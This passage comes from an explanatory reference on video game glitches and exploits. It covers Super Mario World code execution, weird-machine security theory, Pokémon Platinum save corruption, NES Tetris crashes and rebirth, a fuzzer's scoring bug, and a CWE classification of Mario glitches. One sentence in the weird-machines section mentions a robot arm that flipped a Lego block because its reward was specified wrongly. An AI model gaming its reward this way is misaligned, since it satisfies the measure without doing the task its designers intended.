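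The program had contained these faults since 1990, but players took more than 20 years to find and use the first of them. Human times then fell from six minutes to 41 seconds in about five and a half years, so the long delay is little evidence of how hard the trick was to perform. Players first needed to learn that such a trick was possible, and they needed emulators that let them watch memory change.

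### Other games inside the cartridge

Players who can enter their own instructions can do more than jump to the credits. In January 2014, Masterjun's "total control" run turned *Super Mario World* into versions of *Pong* and *Snake* at Awesome Games Done Quick (AGDQ), a charity speedrunning marathon. Hackaday's *Teaching Mario To Play Pong And Snake Through Innumerable Exploits* describes the demonstration as live, on a real console with an unmodified cartridge. A device connected to the controller ports entered the button presses.

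*Submission #4156* (Masterjun, 2014) used the same button presses as the existing speedrun until it gained control of the game, and only what came afterward was new. Gaining control had become a separate problem from deciding what to do with it. The TASVideos judge had to decide whether the submission was different from the speedrun, and accepted it as a separate kind of run, which another run could replace only by doing something more impressive with the control.

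SethBling later entered the code for a whole game by hand, and Digital Trends reports that he was the first player to do so in *Super Mario World* with an ordinary console and controller input. Forward and colleagues report another tool-assisted demonstration, in which players rebuilt *Super Mario World* as *Super Mario Maker* (2015), Nintendo's game for designing Mario levels.

At AGDQ 2015, Cecil and colleagues used two machines at once by running *Pokémon Red* in an adapter that lets an SNES play Game Boy cartridges. A damaged save file set the number of Pokémon in the player's party to 255, although a party holds only six. The game therefore treated memory far past the end of the party list as more Pokémon, and reordering them moved unrelated data. Some of the game's item numbers were also valid processor instructions.

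From there the team broke out of the Game Boy adapter and took control of the SNES. They worked in stages, each giving them a faster way to enter the next. They entered between three and seven bytes a minute in the first stage and 3,840 bytes a second in a later one. At the end the console displayed live messages from viewers on Twitch. That part of the marathon helped raise more than $50,000, and the whole event raised over $1.5 million for cancer research.

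TASVideos members disagreed about what to call the original credits jump. The site put it in a category called "corrupts memory", but one participant argued that "reprograms the game" was more accurate, because the player had not damaged anything. Someone else suggested "reaches undeserved ending". Another participant, Catastrophe, divided glitches into those that stay within the game's rules, those that change stored data, and those that change which instructions run. With the third kind, Catastrophe wrote, the path to victory "did not exist when the game was powered on". A critic replied that the boundary is hard to draw, because changing data also changes what a program does next.

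The boundary between corrupting memory and running arbitrary code is blurry, but players still find it useful. In a run published by TASVideos (2025), the player oddboo allowed any amount of memory corruption but ruled out using arbitrary code to jump to the credits. Oddboo could use such code only to escape from a crash.

### Weird machines

Security researchers have a more general term for what these players are doing, which is programming a "weird machine." Dartmouth College's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the term to a 2009 talk about finding an unintended computer inside an existing program and programming it through carefully chosen inputs. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) explains that attackers increasingly assembled what they needed from pieces of code already in the target instead of bringing their own instructions, and used input data to determine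 the order in which the pieces ran.

Bratus and colleagues treat an exploit as a kind of proof that a program can perform a computation people thought was impossible, and so that somebody had a false belief about the program. They admit that such beliefs are easiest to see in hindsight, and they consider reliably predicting them the central challenge for practical security research.

*Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Dullien, 2017) defines the idea precisely. Dullien starts with the state machine the programmers intended. The real program imitates this machine on a general-purpose computer, whose memory can hold many other patterns. A pattern is a "weird state" if it matches no intended state and is not just a step between two intended states.

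When a program enters a weird state, its routines usually keep running, applying operations written for sensible data to data that makes no sense. Each new input triggers another of these operations, so whoever supplies the input is effectively programming a new machine, called a weird machine. In this account, an exploit is a program for the weird machine that violates a security property, meaning something the specification says must always hold. In *Super Mario World*, moving a shell is normally just a move in the game, but it is also programming if the processor is about to read the shell's position as an instruction.

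Dullien also compares two versions of a small program to show how much design can matter. The program stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets, and reveals a secret only to someone who sends its password. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, so an attacker who makes *n* guesses should succeed with a probability of at most *n*/2^32, or about one in 4.3 billion per guess. Unusually, the attacker can also pause the program once and flip any single bit in its main memory.

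One version keeps the pairs in a simple table and searches it in order. The other, more efficient version links the pairs in a chain, with each pair followed by a pointer to the next. In the chain, flipping one bit of a pointer can make the program start reading an entry one cell too late, so that it treats one of the attacker's own secrets as a password. When the attacker sends that secret, the program deletes the misread entry, which overwrites somebody else's password with a number the attacker knows. The attacker can then use that number to request the other person's secret.

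The table contains no pointers, so a flipped bit can only alter a password or a secret. Dullien proves that the flip helps the attacker no more than about 10,000 extra ordinary requests would, which would raise the chance of a correct guess by roughly 0.0002 percentage points. Both versions do the same job and run only their own instructions, so an attacker can exploit a program without running any new code.

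Attackers still prefer new code when they can get it. Dullien's explanation is that a weird machine is awkward to program because nobody designed it and its instructions have strange effects. This fits *Super Mario World* well, because the console's processor is thoroughly documented. Masterjun used shells, blocks and enemies only until the processor was reading instructions from the controllers, then wrote normal SNES instructions.

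The theory also explains why omitting one minor check can matter so much. The omission exposes all the operations that the rest of the program can perform. *How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory*, a commentary on more recent research into processors, argues that a programmer's mistake is only one of many ways into the same unintended machine, and that closing one leaves others. *Super Mario World* is good evidence for this, because three different faults in its handling of objects lead to the credits. Yet Dullien's table shows that a careful designer can rule out the problem, at least for a small program and a clearly defined attack.

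Experienced players have come to expect something similar. In a 2016 conversation quoted by TASVideos, a player called ais523 assumed that any game has an arbitrary code execution glitch "unless it's very simple, and possibly even then". Past cases support this kind of prediction, but it is a guess about how common these glitches are and doesn't help anyone find one.

The theory of weird machines does not supply that hint either. Dullien stresses that nobody knows in advance how many weird states a program has or how much an attacker can do with them. Security experts have often wrongly judged memory errors harmless. The theory also assumes that someone can say which states and properties the designers intended. Nintendo presumably never wrote down that the credits must follow the final battle, though in this case the intention is obvious.

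A larger gap in Dullien's framework is that it deals with programs that fail to carry out a design, so it offers much less help when the design itself is wrong. The robot arm that turned over a Lego block did not need a weird state, because the mistake was in its reward. Its simulator could have worked exactly as intended.

### Pokémon Platinum and its backup saves

CasualPokePlayer's *DS Pokémon* (2026), a tool-assisted run of *Pokémon Platinum* that TASVideos published on September 9, finishes the game in 20 minutes 8.954 seconds without adding any code. The run damages the save file in a precise way that puts the character outside the normal map, and the character then walks through empty space to the Hall of Fame.

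The game's developer, Game Freak, had made this difficult. TASVideos' *Pokemon Gen 1, 2, and 3 had save corruption* describes several safeguards. The game keeps two copies of the player's progress and always overwrites the older one, so an interrupted save should leave the newer copy intact. Each copy has two blocks, one for general progress and one for stored Pokémon. Each block ends with a short footer containing a counter, which shows how recent the block is, and a checksum, a number calculated from the data and used to detect damage. The game writes the footers last. If the counters in the two newest blocks disagree, it treats the last save as interrupted and loads older progress instead.

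The console's save memory handles data in pages of 256 bytes. The weakness in *Platinum* was that the footer for stored Pokémon crossed from one page into the next, so an interruption at the wrong moment could erase the first part of the footer and leave the rest. The damaged counter then held the highest possible number, so the game always treated that block as the newest. That counter could never match the other block's, so the game kept going back to the older copy of the player's progress.

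That copy was also the one the game would overwrite next. The exploit could therefore use the game's safeguard against interrupted saves to create a file that mixed new and old data. This took a second interruption, and the game would load the file as long as the checksum was right.

The checksum should have caught the mixture, but it has only 16 bits, so a randomly damaged file has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. That is good protection against accidents, but much weaker protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt is effectively random, 65,536 attempts give about a 63 percent chance of at least one match, and 200,000 give about 95 percent. The save file includes the date and time, so CasualPokePlayer could change the checksum by changing the console's clock. TASVideos describes the same limitation in *Super Mario World*, where a well-timed reset can also create a damaged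 save that passes.

The last condition was that *Platinum* stores the player's location twice. When it loads a save, it takes the map from one record and the coordinates from the other. The two records agree in a normal save, but in a half-written one the game can combine a map with coordinates that belong somewhere else. Each record is ordinary on its own, and the game runs its usual instructions on them.

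An earlier run by the same author exploited the Japanese version of *Pokémon Pearl*, in which the first save of a new game lacked one of the safeguards. According to the notes, which TASVideos published under the same title, the game encrypts the data for each Pokémon, and a mismatched key can make an empty space look like a real creature. Of the 65,536 possible keys, one happened to turn empty data into a valid Pokémon carrying a bicycle, which the run needed for its next glitch.

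These games also show how a developer can benefit from past exploits. In the previous generation of *Pokémon* games, players had damaged saves by interrupting their deletion. Game Freak apparently noticed, because the newer games erase the footers first. The international versions of *Pearl* added the protection that the Japanese version lacked, and *HeartGold* and *SoulSilver*, which followed *Platinum*, made the vulnerable footer start on a new page. Each change blocked a known method or a similar one. But a developer who had studied every earlier case would still have needed to notice that one footer in *Platinum* crossed a page boundary, which CasualPokePlayer says happened by chance.

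## NES Tetris: levels nobody was expected to reach

The faults in Nintendo's 1989 *Tetris* for the NES lie on the normal path through the game, so anyone who plays well enough for long enough will run into them. Reaching the strange parts of the Mario and *Pokémon* games, by contrast, takes an unusual action, such as jumping into a wall or interrupting a save. For about thirty years almost nobody could play *Tetris* that well, so its faults did no harm.

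In *Tetris*, pieces made of four squares fall one at a time into a field 10 columns wide and 20 rows high. The player turns each piece and moves it sideways as it falls, and each full row disappears. The level usually rises by one for every ten rows cleared. At higher levels, cleared rows earn more points and, up to level 29, the pieces fall faster. There is no last level, so a game continues until the stacked pieces reach the top.

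### The speed limit at level 29

According to the competitive player biggiemac42 (2022) in *Keeping Classic Tetris Interesting*, pieces fall one row every two frames on levels 19 to 28 and one row every frame from level 29 on. At that speed, a piece falls the whole height of the field in 20 frames, or a third of a second. Holding left or right moves a piece one column every six frames, after an initial delay. Some pieces have to move five columns to reach the edge, which would take at least 24 frames even without the delay, so they land before they get there.

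Players called level 29 the killscreen, and the programmers also seem to have regarded it as the end, since they gave the game no proper way to display a higher level. In *Looking Beyond the NES Tetris Game Crash*, biggiemac42 mentions a December 1989 *Nintendo Power* article whose writer did not seem to know that the pieces sped up at that level. Testing the game a hundred levels later would have seemed like a waste of time.

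The limit applied only to players who held the button down. Thor Aackerlund, who won his age group at the 1990 Nintendo World Championships, tapped the button rapidly instead and claimed to have reached level 30. Players now call this hypertapping, and skilled players can tap about 20 times a second. The technique strains the hand and remained rare until 2018, when 16-year-old Joseph Saelee used it to get past level 30 and win the Classic Tetris World Championship.

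In late 2020 Christopher Martinez, a 14-year-old known as Cheez, showed other players a faster method called rolling. Guinness World Records' *First player to reach the killscreen in Tetris (NES)* describes how it works. The player rests a thumb on the button, a little too lightly to press it, and drums the fingers of the other hand on the back of the controller. Each tap pushes the button up into the thumb. Rolling is less tiring and allows 30 presses a second, the most the game can register because the button has to be up for one frame between presses. By August 2021 Martinez had reached level 44.

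The rolling technique disrupted tournaments, in which the higher score wins. The game multiplies a base score by one more than the level number, and the base is 1,200 points for clearing four lines with a single piece but only 40 for clearing one. When level 29 still ended nearly every game, the player who cleared four lines at a time most often usually won. In a July 2022 match, Michael Artiaga played for four-line clears and finished with 1.6 million points. His opponent, Justin Yu, was 400,000 points behind but still alive, and overtook him in about four minutes by clearing one or two lines at a time. The tournament rule had rewarded efficient play only because players' fingers were too slow to keep going at level 29. Organizers responded by modifying the game so that it speeds up again at a later level.

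### Tables and counters that run out

*Nintendo NES Tetris bugs and mechanics explained*, by negative-seven, traces several of the late faults to tables that the programmers made too short. To display the level, the game looks it up in a table with entries for 0 to 29. On level 30 it reads the next number in memory, which belongs to a list of multiples of ten that starts at 0, so the screen shows "00". On level 31 it reads 10 and prints "0A", because it prints in base 16, where A stands for ten. At much higher levels it reads some of the program's own instructions, including those that draw the level number. The Minus World in *Super Mario Bros.* also occurs because the game doesn't check whether it is reading past the end of a table, but in this case the only result is a wrong level number on the screen.

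The colors go wrong at level 138. The game has ten color schemes and picks one by the last digit of the level number, which it finds by subtracting 10 until another subtraction would give a negative number. But it treats the result as a signed byte, in which 128 stands for −128. At level 138, the first subtraction gives 128, which the game reads as negative, so it stops and uses 138 instead of 8. It then multiplies 138 by 4, because each scheme takes up four bytes. The result, 552, is too large for a byte, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 256, or 40. The color table occupies positions 0 to 39, so the game takes the colors for level 138 from the bytes just past the end of the table.

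Some of the resulting colors are nearly black. In MIT EECS's *A Tetris Space Race*, Yu says he lost a record attempt at about 1,400 lines because the level was so dark that he felt blinded. His family had no remote control to turn up the television's brightness, so he bought one the next day.

The oddest fault is in the rule for moving up a level. The game stores the number of cleared lines in two bytes. One holds the hundreds as an ordinary binary number, so for 1,234 lines it holds 12. The other holds the last two decimal digits, with four bits for each. To decide whether to raise the level, the game takes the lower four bits of the hundreds and the four bits of the tens digit, and reads the eight bits as one binary number. Each hundred lines therefore counts as 16 tens instead of 10. The game subtracts this number from the level and raises the level if the result is negative as a signed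 byte.

If a player starts on level 19, the level first increases at 140 lines, when the number is 16 + 4 = 20. After that it rises every ten lines, as it should, until level 235. The hundreds are stored in four bits, which can only hold 0 to 15, so at 2,300 lines the 23 has wrapped around to 7.

| Lines cleared | Level | Number the game compares | Level minus number | As a signed byte | Does the level rise? |
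|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,290 | 234 | 16 × 6 + 9 = 105 | 129 | −127 | Yes, to 235 |
| 2,300 | 235 | 16 × 7 + 0 = 112 | 123 | 123 | No |
| 3,090 | 235 | 16 × 14 + 9 = 233 | 2 | 2 | No |
| 3,100 | 235 | 16 × 15 + 0 = 240 | −5 | −5 | Yes, to 236 |

Level 235 therefore lasts 810 lines, from line 2,290 to line 3,100. Clearing them takes about 2,025 pieces, since a line has ten squares and a piece has four. With a lower starting level, the long level can come as early as 219, but under the rule it lasts 810 lines for every starting level from 0 to 19.

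### The crash

The way the game adds up points eventually crashes it. The NES processor cannot multiply directly, so to multiply 1,200 points by 155, the game adds 1,200 to the score 155 times. Each addition is slow because the game stores the score as decimal digits. After each one, the game also checks whether the total has passed 999,999, the highest score it can show. According to negative-seven, anyone who has cleared 702 lines must have reached that maximum. From then on, every addition exceeds the maximum, and the game has to reset the score to 999,999 each time.

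At around level 155, this work can take longer than one frame. Many NES games slow down for a moment when this happens. *Tetris* also delays its next step, but the console still interrupts the processor at the end of each frame to update the screen. The interrupt routine and part of the main program store temporary values in the same two bytes of memory. If the interrupt comes while the main program is using those bytes to find its next instruction, the main program resumes with the wrong address and jumps to the wrong place. The game then almost always crashes.

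Each routine works correctly as long as the other isn't using those bytes. At any level a person could play in 1989, the scoring finished in time. In the European version, the crash cannot happen before level 180, presumably because that version draws only 50 frames a second, which leaves more time in each frame.

In December 2023 Yu and 13-year-old Willis Gibson, known as Blue Scuti, competed to be the first person to crash the game. Gibson succeeded on December 21, on level 157, after clearing 1,511 lines. In *Celebrating the first NES Tetris game crash*, biggiemac42 describes a gentle hum replacing the music while the controller stopped working. Guinness World Records gives Gibson's score as 6,850,560, which others had to calculate because the game's display had stopped at 999,999. Fortune (2024) reported that the gaming world took the crash as a victory over the game. Yu crashed it about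 two weeks later, on level 155.

Both players knew roughly where the crash would be. A blogger had described the crash and the strange colors after studying the decompiled code in 2014. In 2021, Nintendo Life reported, the programmer Greg Cannon posted a video of his AI player, StackRabbit, playing until the game broke down. Tetris Interest's *The Rolling Revolution* adds that in 2022 players worked out which events on which levels could trigger a crash, and one of them put the results in a spreadsheet. People reading the code had located this fault nine years before anyone reached it by hand. Nobody did nearly as well with the Minus World, but the 2014 blogger had a program that could play far beyond level 29, and so had a reason to study what happened there.

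The date of Gibson's crash is a poor measure of when it became possible. Yu thinks that several people had been good enough for more than a year, but that most players dislike playing for 40 minutes without a break. He attributes the timing to rolling and to two people deciding to try at the same time.

TechSpot reported in 2024 that players could also turn the crash into arbitrary code execution by controlling where the mistaken jump leads, much as in *Super Mario World*. In one demonstration, the new code changed how the game calculated the score, which prevented further crashes for a while.

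### Back to level 0

The game stores the level in one byte and never checks whether it has reached the maximum, so level 255 leads back to level 0, with its slow speed and small rewards. Players call this rebirth. On October 5, 2024, Artiaga, then 16, became the first person to reach it. Tetris Interest's *Dog Becomes The First Player To Achieve Rebirth In NES Tetris* gives his time as 1 hour, 21 minutes and 24 seconds. He continued to level 91 and finished with 29,486,164 points and 4,216 lines.

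Artiaga played Tetris Gym, a modified version of the game that does not use the slow scoring code and cannot crash. DW had reported that he skillfully avoided the glitches that tend to break the game on high levels, and biggiemac42 wrote *Celebrating New Achievements in NES Tetris* partly to correct such reports. Tetris Gym does reproduce the 810-line level, which is also a dark one, and Artiaga was the first person to get through it. Popular Science's *Is Tetris infinite?* puts the rollover at 3,300 lines. This agrees with the level-up rule, which requires 3,100 lines to reach level 236 and another 200 for the remaining twenty level increases.

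At that time, nobody had played by hand past level 255 and back to level 0 on the original cartridge, and Tetris Interest described this as humanly impossible as far as anyone knew. On levels 247 to 255, the game can crash whenever a piece lands, even if no line disappears. This is probably because the game runs its scoring routine for every piece. On level 247, a piece that clears no lines still makes the routine add zero to the score 248 times.

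In the emulator FCEUX, quad8 had built a run that passed the last level and returned to the first, with inputs timed to avoid the crashes. When someone played the same inputs on a real console, the game crashed on level 160. TASVideos rejected a related run, *m_riss's NES Tetris "Fastest Crash" in 1:10:26.37* (2022), because the player had modified the score display, which prevented a crash that the original game would have had halfway through. The judge cited a warning that FCEUX does not imitate this kind of crash accurately.

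### A fuzzer that goes back and tries again

Antithesis, a company that sells software-testing tools, has run its fuzzer on *Tetris* for years. In 2026 it published an account by the engineer who did most of the work. The company has an interest in looking good, but much of the account is about the engineer's own mistake.

The fuzzer loads a saved state into an emulator, sends random inputs, scores the results and keeps the best states to start from again. It does not learn to play. Because the NES is deterministic, the fuzzer needs to save full copies of the game's memory only occasionally. It can recreate any other moment by loading an earlier copy and replaying the inputs that followed. A fuzzer usually runs 32 emulated consoles at once.

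At first almost every button press was random, and the fuzzer never cleared more than a few lines. In 2020 the engineer limited the random input to sensible moves, in which a piece rotates, moves to a column and drops. The fuzzer grouped its saved states by how many pieces had appeared and which column the last one had landed in, and kept the best state in each group. This took it to about level 15. Colleagues then linked the groups into a network, with a reward for each step from one group to the next, and had the fuzzer look for the path with the highest total reward. An overnight run reached level 41, while the best human player at the time had reached level 38.

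In 2025, with human players far ahead again, the engineer set out to reach rebirth. The new version scored each state as follows:

score = −(Level + 50) × BubbleCount² + 10 × PieceDepth + 30 × LinesCleared + 50 × TetrisReadiness + GameScore

| Term | What it measures | What it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| BubbleCount | Trapped empty squares | On level 100, one costs 150 points, two cost 600 and three cost 1,350 |
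| PieceDepth | How far down each piece came to rest, added up over all pieces | 10 points per unit of depth, which discourages tall stacks |
| LinesCleared | Lines cleared so far | 30 points per line |
| TetrisReadiness | Depth of an open shaft, one column wide, where a straight piece could clear several lines | 0, 50, 250, 700 or 1,500 points for depths of 0 to 4 |
| GameScore | The score on the screen | Its face value, up to 999,999 |

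The level appears only in the penalty for trapped squares, so the formula doesn't directly reward reaching a higher level, and it penalizes holes in the stack more heavily as the level rises. The engineer chose the weights largely by instinct and kept the first combination that worked. The fuzzer also ran a second formula without the readiness term, because on some levels it is safer to clear one line at a time.

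### Why the fuzzer stopped at level 160

The new version soon reached 999,999 points and passed level 150, but then got stuck on level 160. The engineer started another run from a saved state on level 159, and hours later that one was stuck on 160 too. Garbage characters had appeared on the screen at that level, so the engineer assumed the game had become too unstable to continue and put the project aside for other work.

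In January 2026 the engineer searched for a known glitch at 1,600 lines and found none. The engineer then printed the number of cleared lines as the fuzzer read it, and the number went from 1,599 to 1,000.

The fuzzer had been misreading the byte that holds the hundreds. Its code treated the byte as two four-bit decimal digits, so it multiplied the upper half by 1,000 and the lower half by 100. But the game stores the hundreds as an ordinary binary number. The two readings give the same result as long as the upper half is zero.

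| Lines cleared | Hundreds byte | Upper and lower halves | Fuzzer's reading | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 9 | 0 and 9 | 0 × 1,000 + 9 × 100 + 99 = 999 | 9 × 100 + 99 = 999 |
| 1,599 | 15 | 0 and 15 | 0 × 1,000 + 15 × 100 + 99 = 1,599 | 15 × 100 + 99 = 1,599 |
| 1,600 | 16 | 1 and 0 | 1 × 1,000 + 0 × 100 + 0 = 1,000 | 16 × 100 + 0 = 1,600 |

Clearing line 1,600 should have added 30 points to the formula's total. Instead, the lines term fell by 17,970, from 30 × 1,599 = 47,970 to 30 × 1,000 = 30,000. The fuzzer was reaching 1,600 lines, but it scored those states much lower than the ones before them, so it never saved them or continued from them.

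This mistake and the limit on the displayed score together stopped the search. Clearing four lines at about level 160 is worth more than 190,000 points, which would easily have outweighed the loss. But the score had been stuck at 999,999 for some 900 lines, so it was the same for every state the fuzzer compared.

The engineer made the mistake in 2020, after noticing that the code read only the last two digits of the line count and would fail at line 100. The engineer added the hundreds byte, assuming it used the same format. Nintendo's programmers had mishandled the same counter when they wrote the level-up rule. They mixed its two formats and ignored the upper half of the hundreds byte, while the engineer took that half to mean thousands. Both errors appeared only in games far longer than the programmers had any reason to test.

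Once the engineer had corrected the formula, the fuzzer played through the remaining levels and wrapped around to level 0. Unlike Artiaga, it played the unmodified game. But it played in the FCEUX emulator, so the same inputs might well crash a real console. It could also return to any earlier moment after a mistake, whereas Artiaga had to play for 81 minutes without losing.

The company writes that Artiaga had to clear 810 lines on level 235, but later that the fuzzer ran into "the famous glitch" in which a level takes 80. The code and the reports of Artiaga's game support 810, so 80 is almost certainly a mistake. The fuzzer reached level 160 at exactly 1,600 lines, which means that it had started on level 9 or lower. The long level in such games is 219, so the fuzzer's was probably 219 rather than 235.

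### Unfamiliar glitches and helpful pieces

Antithesis reports three glitches that its staff could not find described online. On level 255, the game sometimes froze instead of returning to level 0, showing "FBFBFB" in the score and "FB" in the line count. A few levels before rebirth, one path through the game changed the colors of the whole screen. The third glitch was the garbage on level 160.

The garbage may not be new. In January 2024 biggiemac42 described similar display errors, which players call confetti, though they were expected a few levels later. They appear around the field when the scoring runs late without causing a crash. The other two may be real discoveries, but someone would have to reproduce them on a console to rule out a fault in the emulator. Antithesis notes that it could have found the "FB" glitch by searching its records for any change in the line count other than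 an increase of 0 to 4. The same search would have exposed the engineer's mistake by finding the drop from 1,599 to 1,000.

The fuzzer also seems to have been lucky with its pieces. A screen from deep in one successful run shows more straight pieces, which are the most useful, and fewer of the awkward S and Z shapes. The game updates its random number every frame and uses it to choose each new piece, so landing a piece one frame later can change which piece comes next. The fuzzer tried many versions of each moment and kept those that went well, which would favor versions with good pieces even though nobody had programmed it to influence them.

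That explanation is plausible, but one screen is weak evidence for it. The game's piece selection also has some biases, according to negative-seven. Comparing these piece counts with those from games not selected for success would show how much of the imbalance came from the search.

Tool-assisted speedrunners exploit the same timing on purpose. In October 2026, *ThorWeb's NES Tetris "Mode B" in 00:36.789* improved on a 2020 run in a mode where the player has to clear a set number of lines. ThorWeb used language models to help analyze the game and search for improvements. The two runs are identical for the first 1,671 frames. Slightly different timing then changes the last few pieces, and the new run ends after 2,211 frames instead of 2,217.

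## Classifying 237 Mario glitches

Some of the faults in *Tetris* resemble faults in the Mario games, including the ones that caused the Minus World and the game over at 128 lives. If the same few mistakes keep recurring, programmers could use a list of old ones to decide where to look for new ones. But famous glitches are a poor sample for testing that idea, because people remember them for being strange.

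Forward and colleagues used a larger, less selective sample of 237 glitches from the Super Mario Wiki's pages on four games: *Super Mario Bros.*, *Super Mario Bros. 3* (1988), *Super Mario World* and *Super Mario 64*. They classified each glitch by the programming weakness that made it possible, using categories that software engineers use for ordinary programs.

### Weaknesses and kingdoms

Forward and colleagues sorted the glitches into 32 categories. They took 25 from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalog of software weaknesses maintained by the nonprofit MITRE, and created the other seven for glitches that no entry seemed to fit. Each CWE entry describes a kind of mistake rather than a bug in a particular product. CWE-190, for example, covers numbers that grow too large for the space a program gives them.

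They then grouped the categories by the Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, a broader scheme that Katrina Tsipenyuk, Brian Chess and Gary McGraw published in 2005. The scheme has eight kingdoms, but its creators kept "seven" in the name because they believed people can handle about seven things at once.

| Kingdom | What goes wrong | *Super Mario Bros.* (1985) | *Super Mario Bros. 3* (1988) | *Super Mario World* (1990) | *Super Mario 64* (1996) | All four |
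|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation and representation | The program trusts a value it should check, or stores it badly | 16 (50%) | 15 (28%) | 5 (14%) | 6 (5%) | 42 (18%) |
| API abuse | One piece of code uses another incorrectly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.4%) |
| Time and state | Events happen in the wrong order, or old settings linger | 9 (28%) | 22 (41%) | 14 (39%) | 62 (54%) | 107 (45%) |
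| Errors | The program handles an unusual situation badly | 4 (12%) | 11 (20%) | 6 (17%) | 25 (22%) | 46 (19%) |
| Code quality | The logic is careless or incomplete | 2 (6%) | 5 (9%) | 9 (25%) | 5 (4%) | 21 (9%) |
| Environment | The trouble lies outside the code, here in how a level is built | 1 (3%) | 1 (2%) | 2 (6%) | 16 (14%) | 20 (8%) |
| Total | | 32 | 54 | 36 | 115 | 237 |

Time and state glitches make up almost half of the total. The largest category among them, with 32, is incomplete cleanup, in which the program finishes something but leaves part of it switched on. In *Super Mario Bros.*, if a hammer kills Mario while he is climbing a vine in level 5-2, he can restart the level still climbing a vine that is no longer there. In *Super Mario Bros. 3*, if Mario uses a magic whistle to leave a boat, he can walk on the sea when he arrives, apparently because the game did not turn off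 his ability to cross water.

No glitch fell into the two remaining kingdoms, security features and encapsulation. The Mario games had no copy protection in their code, because copying a cartridge took special hardware. Some other games of the period did, such as *EarthBound* for the SNES, which makes its enemies extremely strong if it detects an illegal copy. Encapsulation concerns how the parts of a program interact. The lack of encapsulation glitches probably has more to do with the method than with the games, since someone who only watches a game can't see how its parts fit together.

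The same problem affects API abuse, whose only example is a crash involving a mole in *Super Mario 64* that pops out of a series of holes. Each time Mario kills the mole, the game runs a routine to choose the next hole. If he kills it from far enough away, no hole is suitable, so the routine returns an empty result and the game crashes trying to use it. Forward and colleagues suspect that similar mistakes cause some of the glitches they classified as errors.

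The paper's text mistakenly gives input validation's share as a third of all the glitches. The table has 42 out of 237, or 18 percent. In the three older games alone, the share is 36 out of 122, or 30 percent, so the sentence may be left over from a draft without *Super Mario 64*.

### Seven weaknesses missing from the catalog

The seven new categories contain 58 of the 237 glitches, or about a quarter.

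| New weakness | Glitches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bad boundary definition | 20 | In *Super Mario 64*, a precise jump from a boundary wall takes Mario onto the castle roof, which should require 120 stars |
| Correct but surprising behavior | 14 | In *Super Mario Bros. 3*, Mario gets too far ahead of a scrolling screen and dies after he has safely entered a pipe |
| Entity limit | 9 | In *Super Mario Bros.*, the game runs out of room for objects and a carnivorous plant in level 8-4 becomes invisible |
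| State exit too early | 5 | In *Super Mario 64*, Mario hops off a shell the instant he gets on, and the level's music starts over without the shell music having played |
| Incorrectly shared behavior | 5 | In *Super Mario Bros.*, a flying bullet in level 6-3 behaves like a moving platform |
| Improper correction of illegal state | 3 | In *Super Mario Bros.*, the game pushes Mario out of a wall in the wrong direction |
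| Failure to appropriately recheck condition | 2 | In *Super Mario Bros. 3*, a growing vine stops growing if it scrolls off the screen |

Joseph Hallett, who co-wrote the paper, suggests in the University of Bristol's *Super Mario hackers’ tricks could protect software from bugs, study finds* that programmers could look for similar bugs in other kinds of software. Forward and colleagues are more cautious in the paper. They note that incorrectly shared behavior resembles an ordinary programming error in which two objects inherit the same code by mistake. Improper correction could be a subtype of an existing CWE entry on exceptional conditions. Entity limits are like running out of memory, which the CWE also covers. But a business program that runs out of memory usually slows down or refuses new work, while a game may leave out an enemy or barrier meant to stop the player.

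Correct but surprising behavior is not really a weakness in the code. For example, players can collect unlimited coins by repeatedly destroying the fire that Bowser breathes. The game normally offers only 100 coins, but the programmers made a coin the reward for destroying fire, and the program gives that reward every time.

Bad boundary definition is the strongest candidate for a new type of weakness. It is also the most specific to games, because most software doesn't simulate a space with walls. Forward and colleagues think it probably belongs in the CWE, and they wonder whether virtual reality developers will repeat the mistakes game designers have made for decades.

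### Fewer number errors, more timing errors

Between 1985 and 1996, the share of glitches due to input validation fell from 50 to 5 percent, while the share due to time and state rose from 28 to 54 percent. The number of input validation glitches also fell, from 16 to 6, even though the total more than tripled, so the longer list for *Super Mario 64* does not fully explain their smaller share.

Forward and colleagues suggest that Nintendo's programmers got better at avoiding basic errors. Toshihiko Nakago programmed all three of the older games, so he had time to learn. They also credit the C programming language and its better tools for catching mistakes. They believe Nintendo used C for both *Super Mario World* and *Super Mario 64*. Meanwhile, the games became more complicated, with more objects in more states that could interfere with one another.

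The reconstructed source code supports the claim that *Super Mario 64* was written in C. The paper cites no evidence for the same claim about *Super Mario World*, and its wording ("would have") reads like an assumption. That claim is doubtful because programmers usually wrote SNES games in assembly language. If it is wrong, C cannot explain why the input share halved between *Super Mario Bros. 3* and *Super Mario World*, although experience still could.

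The move to three dimensions probably also accounts for part of the change. Sixteen of the 20 boundary glitches are in *Super Mario 64*, where designers had to close off large open spaces instead of a side-scrolling strip.

These figures count wiki entries and don't measure the number or importance of the underlying mistakes. The paper puts only two *Super Mario 64* glitches under integer overflow, yet shortening Mario's coordinates made many related tricks possible.

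### Could the older games have predicted the newer one?

*Super Mario 64* was the last of the four games, so we can test how many of its glitches belong to categories its programmers could have known from the three older games. Forward and colleagues did not calculate this, so the figures here are this reference's own, calculated from their table. Nine categories appear in *Super Mario 64* but in none of the older games.

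| Category with no earlier example | Meaning | Glitches in *Super Mario 64* |
|---|---|---|
| Time-of-check to time-of-use | The program acts on a check that has gone out of date | 17 |
| Incomplete internal state distinction | The program is mistaken about which state it is in | 7 |
| Missing initialization of a variable | The program never gives a value its starting setting | 5 |
| State exit too early | An object leaves one state before the next is ready | 5 |
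| Deadlock | Parts of the program wait for each other forever | 3 |
| Use of uninitialized resource | The program uses something it has not yet set up | 2 |
| Range comparison without minimum check | The program checks that a number is not too high, but not that it is not too low | 2 |
| Integer underflow | A number falls below the lowest value it can hold | 1 |
| Unchecked return value | The program ignores a warning in a routine's answer | 1 |
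| Total | | 43 |

These 43 glitches are 37 percent of the game's 115. They include the game's largest category, the check-then-use errors behind the rabbit trick and the zero-second race. The other 72 glitches belong to categories with at least one earlier example.

The list would have helped more with some categories of those 72 than with others. Fifteen are cases of incomplete cleanup, and the older games had 17 such cases. A programmer who knew that could have gone through every action that Mario can finish or abandon and made sure the game reset everything connected with it. This specific check might have prevented many of the 15.

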